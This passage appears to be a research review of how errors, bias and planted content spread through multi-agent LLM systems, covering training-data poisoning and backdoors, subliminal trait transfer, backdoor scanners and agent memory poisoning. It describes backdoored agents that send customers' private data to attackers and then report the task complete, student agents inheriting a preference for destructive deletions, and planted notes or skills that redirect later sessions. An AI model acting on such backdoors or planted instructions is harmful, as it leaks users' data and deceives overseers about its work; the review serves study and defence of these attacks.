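Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between 10.6% and 16.2% to rounding and format changes, which can hide a number from the software. But the multiplication also assumes that the checks catch errors independently, and the results contradict this. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. Independent checks with these rates would have caught 89.4%.

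The third escape probability, 89.3%, is also easy to misread, because the margins of error imply that each rate is a share of all 346 planted errors, including those that had already disappeared from the text. The last column below roughly corrects for this by dividing the share caught by the share still present.

| Handoff | Escape probability | Caught, of all planted errors | Still in the text | Caught, of those still there |
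|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 24.6% | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst to writer | 48.3% | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer to reviewer | 89.3% | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

Checking gets harder once a number is part of a narrative, but the escape probabilities greatly overstate how much harder. They count many errors as having escaped the third check when those errors were no longer present.

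A similar doubt applies to the 23.7% of planted errors that neither GPT-4o nor the matching software detected in the final report. Some of these errors may have dropped out of the report. In the later runs without checks, which used a different model, 39% of the false figures dropped out.

A survival rate of 60.7% also means that the chain dropped some of the original false figures, whereas a single model answering directly would have passed on all of its own. The chain causes harm by adding new errors to those that remain. In the Boeing example, one wrong number led to a false growth rate and a false explanation, which the survival rate does not include.

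### Five hundred chains without planted errors

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) let errors arise naturally. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten subjects, including DNA, vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent saw the original question and every earlier answer.

The researchers split each answer into single factual claims, so "Photosynthesis occurs in chloroplasts and produces glucose" would become two. They compared each claim with a list of verified facts, had a language model judge it, and combined the results into a score from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported). To follow a claim along the chain, they matched it with the most similar claim in the next answer.

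The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 over two agents and from 0.422 to 0.272 over three. When an agent passed on an answer, the next one corrected 35.2% of the tracked claims and weakened another 19.4%. It preserved 21.3% as hallucinations and made 7.3% worse. Some of the improvement came from cutting, as 11.4% of claims disappeared. In another 3.8%, a later agent distorted or removed something true. Factual accuracy fell slightly over three agents, from 0.789 to 0.769.

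These averages don't show that longer chains are better, because the models always appeared in the same order. GPT-5.3's average score exactly matches the average for first place, and Llama's matches the score for third, so GPT-5.3 must have gone first in all of these chains and Llama third in every chain of three. The fall might reflect Llama's style of answering as much as the benefit of adding a third model.

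A further test tried all six orders of the three models, which helps to separate the effect of the last model from that of the chain. Chains scored 0.263 and 0.271 when Llama came last, 0.286 and 0.304 when DeepSeek did, and 0.326 and 0.338 when GPT-5.3 did (lower is better), so the choice of last model matters. But GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 in first place, the same as a single agent, so it did about a fifth better after reading two other answers. Its factual accuracy barely changed, but the better score is the study's best evidence that the chain itself helped.

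It is less clear whether the mix of models helped, because Jamshidi and colleagues don't report chains of three agents that all run on the same model. A single model that revised its own answer scored 0.371, worse than every mixed chain. An agent that retrieved documents scored lower than the self-revising model and had the highest factual accuracy of any method they compared. They also describe chains of five and seven agents, and runs with planted errors, but give no results for them.

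The score can count a true claim as unsupported if it isn't close to anything on the list of verified facts, so an agent can improve its score by replacing specific statements with safe ones.

Jamshidi and colleagues' agents had two advantages over Singh and Pawar's: they could see the original question, and they probably already knew a good deal about the subjects. A model that knows how photosynthesis works can correct another model's account of it, but it can't work out Boeing's costs from general knowledge.

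### Repetition in a group

A claim can also spread because several agents repeat it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in groups of agents and recorded how many came to state it or rely on it. They fitted the results to a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. If k colleagues hold the claim, and each has a chance β of persuading an agent in a given round, the agent adopts it with probability

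1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

In groups where agents exchanged messages freely, β was 0.37, meaning that one agent would persuade another 37% of the time and three would do so 75% of the time. The formula treats the three as independent, although all may be repeating the same original mistake. In chains, β was higher, at 0.92, but each agent heard from fewer others.

By the end, 92% of agents in the chains had the claim, as did 98% in the freely communicating groups and all agents in the groups built around a central agent. Agents almost never dropped the claim, with a fitted probability of at most 2.5% per round.

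That seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' results. They didn't plant errors, and they report that mistakes were amplified 17.2 times when agents worked separately but only 4.4 times with a coordinator. They measured the extra work that coordination failures caused, not false answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Both findings are also plausible for the same design, because everything passes through the coordinator. It can stop an error before other agents see it, but if it accepts the error, every other agent gets it.

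### Chains that become more decided

*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) tested groups of agents for bias using 70 scenarios, such as choosing who should receive a kidney or a visa. Each scenario had three candidates who differed in age, gender and race. An agent gave each candidate a probability, with the three adding up to 1, and explained its reasons. The next agent read those reasons before doing the same.

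The researchers treated an equal split as unbiased and measured the departure from it with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For three candidates, their calculation comes to

⅔ × (highest probability − lowest probability)

A split of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.267, and a split of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.400.

In a plain chain of four identical agents, the score rose for seven of eight models. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 0.270 to 0.384, which means the average gap between its first and last choices grew from 0.40 to 0.58. GPT-4o's rose from 0.077 to 0.109, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell, from 0.149 to 0.119.

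Giving the agents different professions didn't prevent the rise. Adding an agent to criticise the others helped for most models, but the effect didn't last. With DeepSeek-V3, the critic lowered the score from 0.147 to 0.091, and the agent that wrote the summary raised it back to 0.148. Agents that read all the earlier opinions became more lopsided than agents that read only the latest one. Reading more opinions doesn't give an agent more evidence, and here the extra opinions seem to have had an effect like that of the repeated claim in Xie and colleagues' groups.

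Adding one sentence of background could also skew the agents' choices. In a visa scenario, a Gemini model split its probability almost evenly among the candidates. After the researchers added a remark that young people are often behind innovative achievements, the first agent gave the youngest candidate a probability of 0.6, and the next three gave 0.7.

The experiment is weaker evidence of prejudice than its title suggests, because the instructions told the agents to consider age, race and gender. An equal split also isn't always fair. In the kidney scenario, the candidates were aged 50, 80 and 90, and a doctor might also favour the youngest on medical grounds. The score shows that a chain's preference grows stronger, whether or not that preference is justified.

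A lower score is not always an improvement. In one published example, three agents favoured the same person for a date. The fourth split its vote almost evenly, but for a reason irrelevant to the choice, that all three candidates had reasonable insurance claims for water damage.

Li and colleagues also found that a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents favoured younger people, women and Black people in its final choice of candidates. They report only the final choices, so we can't tell how much of this preference the first agent already had.

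### Biased agents and an unbiased predictor

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict which school students would fail a course, and gave some of the agents a hidden instruction to favour one sex in borderline cases. Their bias score added the fall in the predicted failure rate for the favoured sex to the rise for the other. For example, if the instruction lowered women's predicted rate from 30% to 20% and raised men's from 30% to 35%, the score would be 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

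The experiment compared a single predicting agent with two larger systems. The first added an agent that explained patterns in the data. The second also added a judge agent and a statistical model trained on student records, which the hidden instruction did not affect. When the statistical model and the predicting agent agreed on whether a student would fail, the system used the statistical model's estimate. When they disagreed, the judge decided. The table gives the scores for a mathematics course when every agent had an instruction to favour women.

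| Model | One agent | Two agents | Three agents and the statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.132 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.497 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.161 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.296 | 0.226 | 0.143 |

Two biased agents together were more biased than one for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, and less biased for the other three models. With the statistical model, four of the five systems were less biased than a single biased agent. The fifth, GPT-5.4, was more biased, but the increase was within the margin of error.

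Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that groups amplify bias by more than the sum of their members' biases. Their main example is Gemini 3 in the largest system. Biasing its three agents one at a time gave scores that add up to 0.188, while biasing all three together gave 0.366. GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. But for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, the score with all three biased was lower than the sum, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every model.

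The finding about the statistical model is more convincing. When only the predicting agent was biased, the largest system scored 74% lower on average than the two-agent system. The statistical model used the students' records instead of the other agents' opinions, so the hidden instruction couldn't affect it. The protection weakened when the judge was biased too, because the judge settled the disagreements.

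### Debates about income and credit

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, studied groups of three agents drawn from ten models, without planting any errors or bias. Twelve groups predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether a bank customer was a high credit risk. Agents discussed each case until they all agreed, for up to five rounds. In one format they read one another's answers from the start, and in the other they first wrote their own drafts.

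The main measure of bias was the difference in accuracy between predictions about men and about women. Three of the income groups show how much the results varied:

| Members | Each model alone | Shared discussion | Separate drafts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
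| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The first group was more biased than any of its members, and the second was less biased than any of them. Writing separate drafts first helped the second group but not the third. Each income test covered only 488 people, so a change of two or three percentage points could come from about a dozen different answers.

Across all the groups, the accuracy gap fell by a median of 3% for income and 8% for credit. Most of the other measures fell too, though the gap in precision (the share of positive predictions that were right) tended to rise. In the worst 5% of comparisons, however, the accuracy gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit.

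Madigan and colleagues conclude that a developer can't predict a group's bias from its members' biases and has to test the group itself. That seems right, but the largest increases can be misleading. Each comparison is between the group and one member, so a group can look much worse because that member had very little bias. With separate drafts, for example, the third group's gap was 24% larger than Claude's but 37% smaller than Grok's.

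### Planted errors and natural ones

Groups did worst when their models had only each other's text to work from, as in Singh and Pawar's unchecked chain, or kept repeating a claim, as in Xie and colleagues' groups. They did better when some part of the system had its own source of information, such as a model's knowledge of biology or a statistical model trained on the records. Debate without such a source gave mixed results.

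This pattern comes from comparing different studies, so it is suggestive at best. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a finding that most comparisons of agent arrangements can't separate the effects of structure from those of who sees which information. The studies with the most alarming results planted a false claim or asked for a biased choice, while Jamshidi and colleagues and Madigan and colleagues let errors arise naturally and found modest average improvements.

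Singh and Pawar's experiment measures how often planted errors survive but not how often errors occur naturally, so a developer can't use it alone to predict how many false figures will reach a report. Suppose a research agent gets 2% of its figures wrong. If natural errors survived as often as the planted ones, about 1.2% of the original figures would still be wrong when they reached an unchecked report. If the agent got 10% wrong, about 6% would be.

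Natural errors may also behave differently from those inserted by software. A number that software has altered at random can clash with the rest of the text, for example if a total no longer adds up, which makes it easier to notice. If an agent copies last year's costs by mistake, the figure is still in the accounts, so a check that looks only for matching numbers could miss it. Agents that run on the same model may also share a misconception. Singh and Pawar didn't test errors smaller than 5%, which they think may be more common in some fields.

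Tests that use hidden instructions are an even less direct guide to inherited bias, because they measure how readily a model obeys. GPT-5.4's low scores show that it largely ignored an instruction to favour one sex. Wu and colleagues subtract any gap that existed before the instruction, so the scores don't show whether the model treats men and women equally without it.

To test how closely planted errors resemble natural ones, researchers could collect mistakes from ordinary runs, plant copies in new runs of the same chain, and compare how many of each reach the final report. Repeating the test after giving every agent the source documents would show how much of the harm comes from the handoff.

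## Experiments on poisoned training data

Because Singh and Pawar planted false figures while their agents were running, the next run could start without those figures. Poisoned training data changes the model itself, and every agent that runs on the model inherits the change. A user can't find and delete that change the way they could a false note in an agent's memory.

### How planted material gets into a model

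Pretraining text comes largely from the public web, which anyone can add to. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

Fine-tuning is also vulnerable to poisoning. It continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, which developers often get from contractors or public collections. An attacker could also publish a model that contains a backdoor and wait for developers to build on it.

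Training agents on recorded tasks gives attackers another way to poison the data. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks, record its trajectories and train a cheaper "student" model to imitate them. If a web page tricks the teacher into a harmful action, the student learns that action from the recording. The attacker only needs to control a page or tool that the teacher uses, and doesn't need access to the dataset.

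Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor lies in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a virus scanner has no malicious program to find. The trigger is often a fixed phrase, but it can also be a topic or a style of writing. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, and other work in which the trigger was fine-tuning, so a developer who adapted the model this way would switch on the backdoor without knowing it.

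### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested how much poisoned text an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). At the standard ratio of text to parameters, the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

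The researchers chose a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size tested.

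Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. At the average length of these documents, 0.1% would be about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest, so growth in training data would gradually make the attack impractical. If 250 documents are enough at every size, one person could write them all, and a larger training set would give that person more places to put them.

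The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in the study's other tests. In one, a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the attack succeeded with a given number of poisoned ones.

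The pattern might not continue in the models people use, many of which are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training sets, so the experiment doesn't show how many pages an attacker would have to publish for 250 to pass a developer's filters. They also didn't post-train the pretrained models, and they describe earlier evidence on whether backdoors persist through post-training as inconclusive. In the German test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

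Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour. An attacker who wants an agent to misuse a tool in a particular situation may need more poisoned examples, and Souly and colleagues leave that question open.

### Poisoned recordings of agents at work

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested this kind of behaviour but poisoned fine-tuning data instead of pretraining text. They trained small open models on recorded trajectories and tested them on two standard sets of agent tasks, simulated customer service and web browsing. The backdoor made the agent send private information to an outside address whenever the trigger appeared in something it read.

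| How the poison got in | Tasks | Poisoned examples | Share of the data | Tasks with a leak when the trigger was present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly into the dataset | Customer service | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Directly into the dataset | Customer service | 80 | 2% | 1% |
| Directly into the dataset | Customer service | 100 | 2.5% | 97% |
| Directly into the dataset | Web browsing | 454 | 1% | 99% |
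| Through a tool the teacher used | Customer service | 200 | 5% | 100% |
| Through pages the teacher visited | Web browsing | 1,242 | 2.3% | 92% |

The jump between 80 and 100 examples suggests that a filter could stop an attack without finding every poisoned example, if it brought the number below the threshold. But a developer wouldn't know the threshold. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples, models of 14 and 32 billion parameters leaked data in more than 99% of cases.

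Poisoning was hard to detect from ordinary task performance because an agent can leak data and still finish its task. Agents trained on directly poisoned data completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data. When the poison came through the teacher's tool, fine-tuning raised success on customer-service tasks from 23% to 44%, so a developer who checked only task completion would have seen a clear improvement. In a variant where the trigger sent the agent to the attacker's website, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which a developer who tested with the trigger present would probably notice.

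When the poison came through the teacher's environment, the trigger was itself a prompt injection, which the student models might have obeyed even without the poisoned training. Boisvert and colleagues therefore showed the students the same text before fine-tuning. The students obeyed it 17% of the time in customer service and 41% of the time on the web. Fine-tuning raised those rates to 100% and 92%.

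Further training didn't remove the backdoors. After the researchers fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time. They had poisoned a quarter to a half of the original examples, so the result may not apply to a lightly poisoned model. A test of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, began with a poisoning rate of only 5%. Three rounds of practice on clean tasks raised task success from 35% to 45% but left the leak rate above 99%. The reward depended only on completing the task, and the trigger never appeared during training, so nothing discouraged the leak.

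The researchers also screened the training data with four guardrail models, which are trained to spot unsafe content. None of them flagged more than 8% of the directly poisoned examples. On the web data in which pages had tricked the teacher, one flagged 69% of poisoned examples with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues point out that several hundred poisoned examples would remain, more than the 225 at which they first saw any effect. That seems too pessimistic about this filter, since the 99% result required 454. But the same filter flagged only 10% of poisoned examples in the customer-service data.

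### Why a backdoor can do more harm in an agent

A chatbot without tools receives mainly what its user types, so an attacker depends on the user to include the trigger. An agent also reads web pages, emails and tool results, many of them written by strangers. In a hypothetical case where one page in 10,000 contains the trigger and an agent reads 40 pages per task, the chance of meeting the trigger is 0.4% in one task but 33% over 100 tasks. An attacker who knows which sites an agent visits could make those chances much higher. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, notes that a backdoored component can stay inactive until the agent reaches a particular stage of using a tool.

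Poisoning can also make an agent take harmful actions. In one of Boisvert and colleagues' examples, the trigger looks like a routine privacy notice in a customer record that a tool returns. The agent sends the customer's address and payment details to an outside server, then goes back to the order and politely reports that the change is complete, so the customer sees nothing unusual.

The experiments measured such leaks in simulated shops and websites, using models that the researchers had poisoned themselves. None of these studies tested the same backdoored model with the same trigger both as a chatbot and as an agent, so the claim that the agent does more harm is an inference, though a fairly safe one where only the agent has access to private data. The claim that 250 web pages could make a leading company's agent steal data is a weaker inference, because it combines the two main results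 and neither study tested an agent built on a model with poisoned pretraining data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from training data that never mentions it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only replies made of numbers and basic punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

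More harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers took a GPT-4.1 model that had become broadly hostile after training on insecure code, used it to generate number sequences, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining data gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions. The rate was about 8% for a student trained on the teacher's correct solutions to school maths problems, with anything suspicious removed. It was below 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

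The effect depends on the teacher and student being closely related. Cloud and colleagues prove that if both start with the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, a student trained to imitate the teacher's output on any subject will almost always move in a similar direction. In their experiments, traits rarely passed between different base models. Putting the number sequences in a model's context had no effect, so an agent that reads such data during a task should be safe from this problem.

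In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to favour deleting files and accounts, then recorded its plans for safe tasks such as writing reports. They threw out every plan that mentioned deletion or anything similar, and trained a student agent on the rest. They then gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a milder action.

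The student's first choice was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training. Some of that gap arose because the student also learned the teacher's terse style, which led it to act at once instead of investigating. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same style but preferred reversible actions, made a destructive first choice 6.9% of the time. When the agents could investigate first and their actions took effect, 33.9% of the biased student's runs ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the control and 6.4% for the model without this training.

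Individual students varied widely around these averages. Three students trained in the same way, on data from three separately trained teachers, made destructive first choices 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8% of the time. Nearly all the students obeyed when a task explicitly ruled out deletion. So the training changed what the agent did when its instructions left it a choice, and a developer could reduce the danger by writing more specific instructions.

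The filter itself may have passed the trait to the student. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teachers' plans but almost none of the controls', so the student saw an unusual selection of tasks. A reviewer could approve every remaining plan and still miss that pattern. Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the trait.

Subliminal learning may also depend on how developers train the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so neither the agent results nor the owl results show whether the effect requires LoRA. The theorem doesn't rely on LoRA, but it covers only a single small training step and doesn't predict how strong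 the effect will be after full training.

There is little evidence so far that backdoors spread this way. Dang and colleagues trained one teacher to be destructive only when a trigger phrase was present, and its students inherited none of that behaviour. But the teacher had learned this behaviour only weakly, so students might still inherit a stronger backdoor.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

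Since a poisoned model can pass ordinary tests, researchers have looked for ways to find the trigger in the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner, built at Microsoft, that relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text under 510 settings. A poisoned model often reproduces its training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects recurring strings and tests each as a possible trigger. It looks for strings that the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and that make its output more predictable and unlike its usual answers. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

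The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models in which the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six in which it produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, which would matter to anyone scanning thousands of public models. The final check differed between the two behaviours, so a user would need some idea of what kind of misbehaviour to test for.

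Part of a trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner didn't have to recover the exact phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to respond only to the exact phrase. They also focused on fixed phrases, and triggers based on meaning look much harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the subject, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports that a different method recovered meaning-based triggers from simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

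In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing such methods. They assumed that the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model for comparison. Their most successful method added each of about 24,000 tokens to a set of prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

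That result makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers had put the true trigger on the list. A defender could test every token in the vocabulary, but testing longer phrases quickly becomes impractical, since 32,000 tokens allow about a billion two-token phrases. In some models, the trigger also didn't stand out. In one, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe. Hughes and colleagues note that a model so easily misled is suspicious even if nobody finds the trigger. They conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

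Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity for signs that a backdoor has activated. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews tests in which simple classifiers did this without knowing the trigger. Given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one normal case, the classifiers ranked the first as more suspicious over 99% of the time. But the researchers had built those models for the tests, and according to the review, the signal may differ in other models or disappear if an attacker trains the model to evade the classifier.

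Detecting a trigger also doesn't provide a way to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Suppressing certain other features did prevent the switch.

This kind of monitoring is harder with agents because their normal work varies so much. Boisvert and colleagues tried a detector that learns normal internal activity and flags departures from it. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless web tasks, because the examples it had learned from were too different from the agents' work.

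## Experiments on poisoned memory

An attacker who can't change a model's training data may still be able to plant a false note in the memory of an agent that runs on the model. The model's weights stay the same, so scanning them for a backdoor wouldn't detect the attack.

An attack succeeds only if the agent writes the poisoned content to memory, retrieves it and uses it, so an experiment that measures only the write rate will overstate the danger.

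Early experiments assumed conditions that favored the attacker. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) notes that AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, assumed the attacker could directly edit the agent's memory or reference documents. MINJA, the attack in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), didn't need that access. The attacker sends ordinary-looking requests that lead the agent to save false entries in its own memory. This puts other people at risk only if they share the agent's memory, as hospital staff might. In most newer experiments, the attacker controls only a document, email or web page that the agent will read.

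### Four ways into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which agents write to long-term memory:

- An agent may store something on explicit instruction. A user might ask it to remember a seat preference, but the agent may also obey a similar request hidden in a web page.
- It may follow a standing policy from its developer, such as to save anything that seems important. An attacker then needs no instruction at all, only a false statement that looks worth keeping.
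- It may save a summary at compaction. If the same false claim appears several times in different words, the model may take the repetition as a sign of importance and keep the claim.
- It may turn a finished task into a skill, which is a written procedure that it follows when a similar task comes up. If an attacker's material added a harmful step to the original task, the skill can include that step.

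Only the first requires the agent to mistake outside text for a command. In the other three, the agent uses its own judgement about what to keep, and the planted text can look like ordinary information. Dash and colleagues also note that the software usually stores whatever the model chooses without checking it or recording where it came from.

### Two agents with the same model

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a test with 3,240 cases. In each case, an agent carries out a task such as reading a file or handling an email, and the material contains planted text. A language model then judges whether the agent's memory holds the attacker's message. If it does, a new session opens with a related request, and the researchers check whether the agent's response reflects the message.

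The researchers tested two publicly available agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives the write rate and how often the notes that the agent wrote influenced the later session.

| Route into memory | OpenClaw: write rate | OpenClaw: later influence | Hermes: write rate | Hermes: later influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
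| Instruction that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Claim repeated until compaction | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Invented record of an earlier success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Harmful step in a new skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

Multiplying the two rates for each route and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Both ran the same model, so the eightfold gap must come from the software around it.

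Hermes writes to memory more freely than OpenClaw. Its standing policy lets in more material, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, which a long document can easily trigger. The difference is greatest for plausible false facts, which Hermes stored nearly eight times as often.

Hermes also loads its saved memory automatically at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw sees a note only if the model searches for it. The influence figures combine retrieval and use, so the sessions behind OpenClaw's 17% include some in which it never searched. If both agents were equally likely to follow a note once they had seen it, OpenClaw would have retrieved the planted note only about a quarter of the time.

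The same features also make an agent useful, because one that saves little and rarely searches its notes will forget the user's preference for an aisle seat as readily as the attacker's message. MPBench doesn't measure how much usefulness OpenClaw loses in exchange for its lower rates, so the results don't show which design is better overall.

The researchers tested only one model, so the exact percentages may not hold for others. Every follow-up request was related to the planted note, so the influence rates don't show how the note would affect unrelated work. In the email, Slack and web cases, the software gave the agent the planted text in a labelled block, with an instruction to treat the contents as untrusted. That may have made the agents more careful than they would be with a page they had found themselves.

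### Poisoned skills

A poisoned skill can do more direct harm than a false fact because the agent follows it as a procedure. For example, a booking agent might read a fake account of a successful trip in which the traveller's passport details went to an outside "verification" site. If the agent turns that account into a general skill for booking trips, it may send the next traveller's details to the same site.

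On Hermes, 58% of attempts to plant such a step succeeded, and 62% of the resulting skills influenced a later task. Hermes also revises its skills as it uses them. Dash and colleagues argue that this can entrench a harmful step, because the agent treats each error-free run as confirmation and may add later steps that depend on the harmful one. That seems plausible, but each case in MPBench has only one follow-up session, so the test can't show whether it happens.

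Several later papers describe attacks on the process that turns an agent's experience into skills. *SkillJack* (2026) reports attacks on two independently built systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill. The systems' extraction step tended to filter out or expose openly malicious wording, but more neutral wording survived with the harmful action intact. A reviewer who read only the finished skill would therefore see what looked like advice the agent had worked out for itself.

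An agent can't avoid poisoned memory by learning only from its successes. In *SkillPoison* (2026), the harmful lesson comes from experiences that the system has verified as successful. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026), the attacker can only supply practice tasks. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* describes an attack spread over several tasks that each look harmless.

Sometimes an agent learns a bad rule from a real event. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a defence that writes its own security rules after observing a real attack. An attacker can lead it to adopt a rule that still blocks the original attack but also refuses legitimate actions. Models in the hiring game similarly drew lasting rules about groups from a few early results, but here an attacker chose those results.

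### Notes that wait for a related task

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested six models, measuring separately the writing, retrieval and use of a poisoned note. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning, because the note does nothing until a relevant conversation or task comes up. The attacker controls one document that the user shares with the assistant, but cannot access the assistant's memory or later sessions.

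The researchers paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with 700 false memories. 500 were meant to change what the assistant says, for example by recording a false brand preference, political view or health condition. The other 200 were meant to change what an agent does, for example where it sends exported files. The researchers used automated search to find one reusable text that carried every false memory.

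The table shows the results when the model controlled its own memory tool. The use rates are for later requests related to the planted note, given that the note is in the model's context. The last two columns give estimates of how often the whole attack would succeed on related requests when a separate model chooses which notes to retrieve.

| Model | Write rate: conversation | Write rate: action | Use rate: conversation | Use rate: action | Whole attack: conversation | Whole attack: action |
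|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% | 41% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% | 58% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% | 52% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% | 74% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% | 69% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% | Not given | Not given |

The whole-attack figures come from a separate calculation with somewhat different write and use rates, so they don't exactly equal the product of the other columns.

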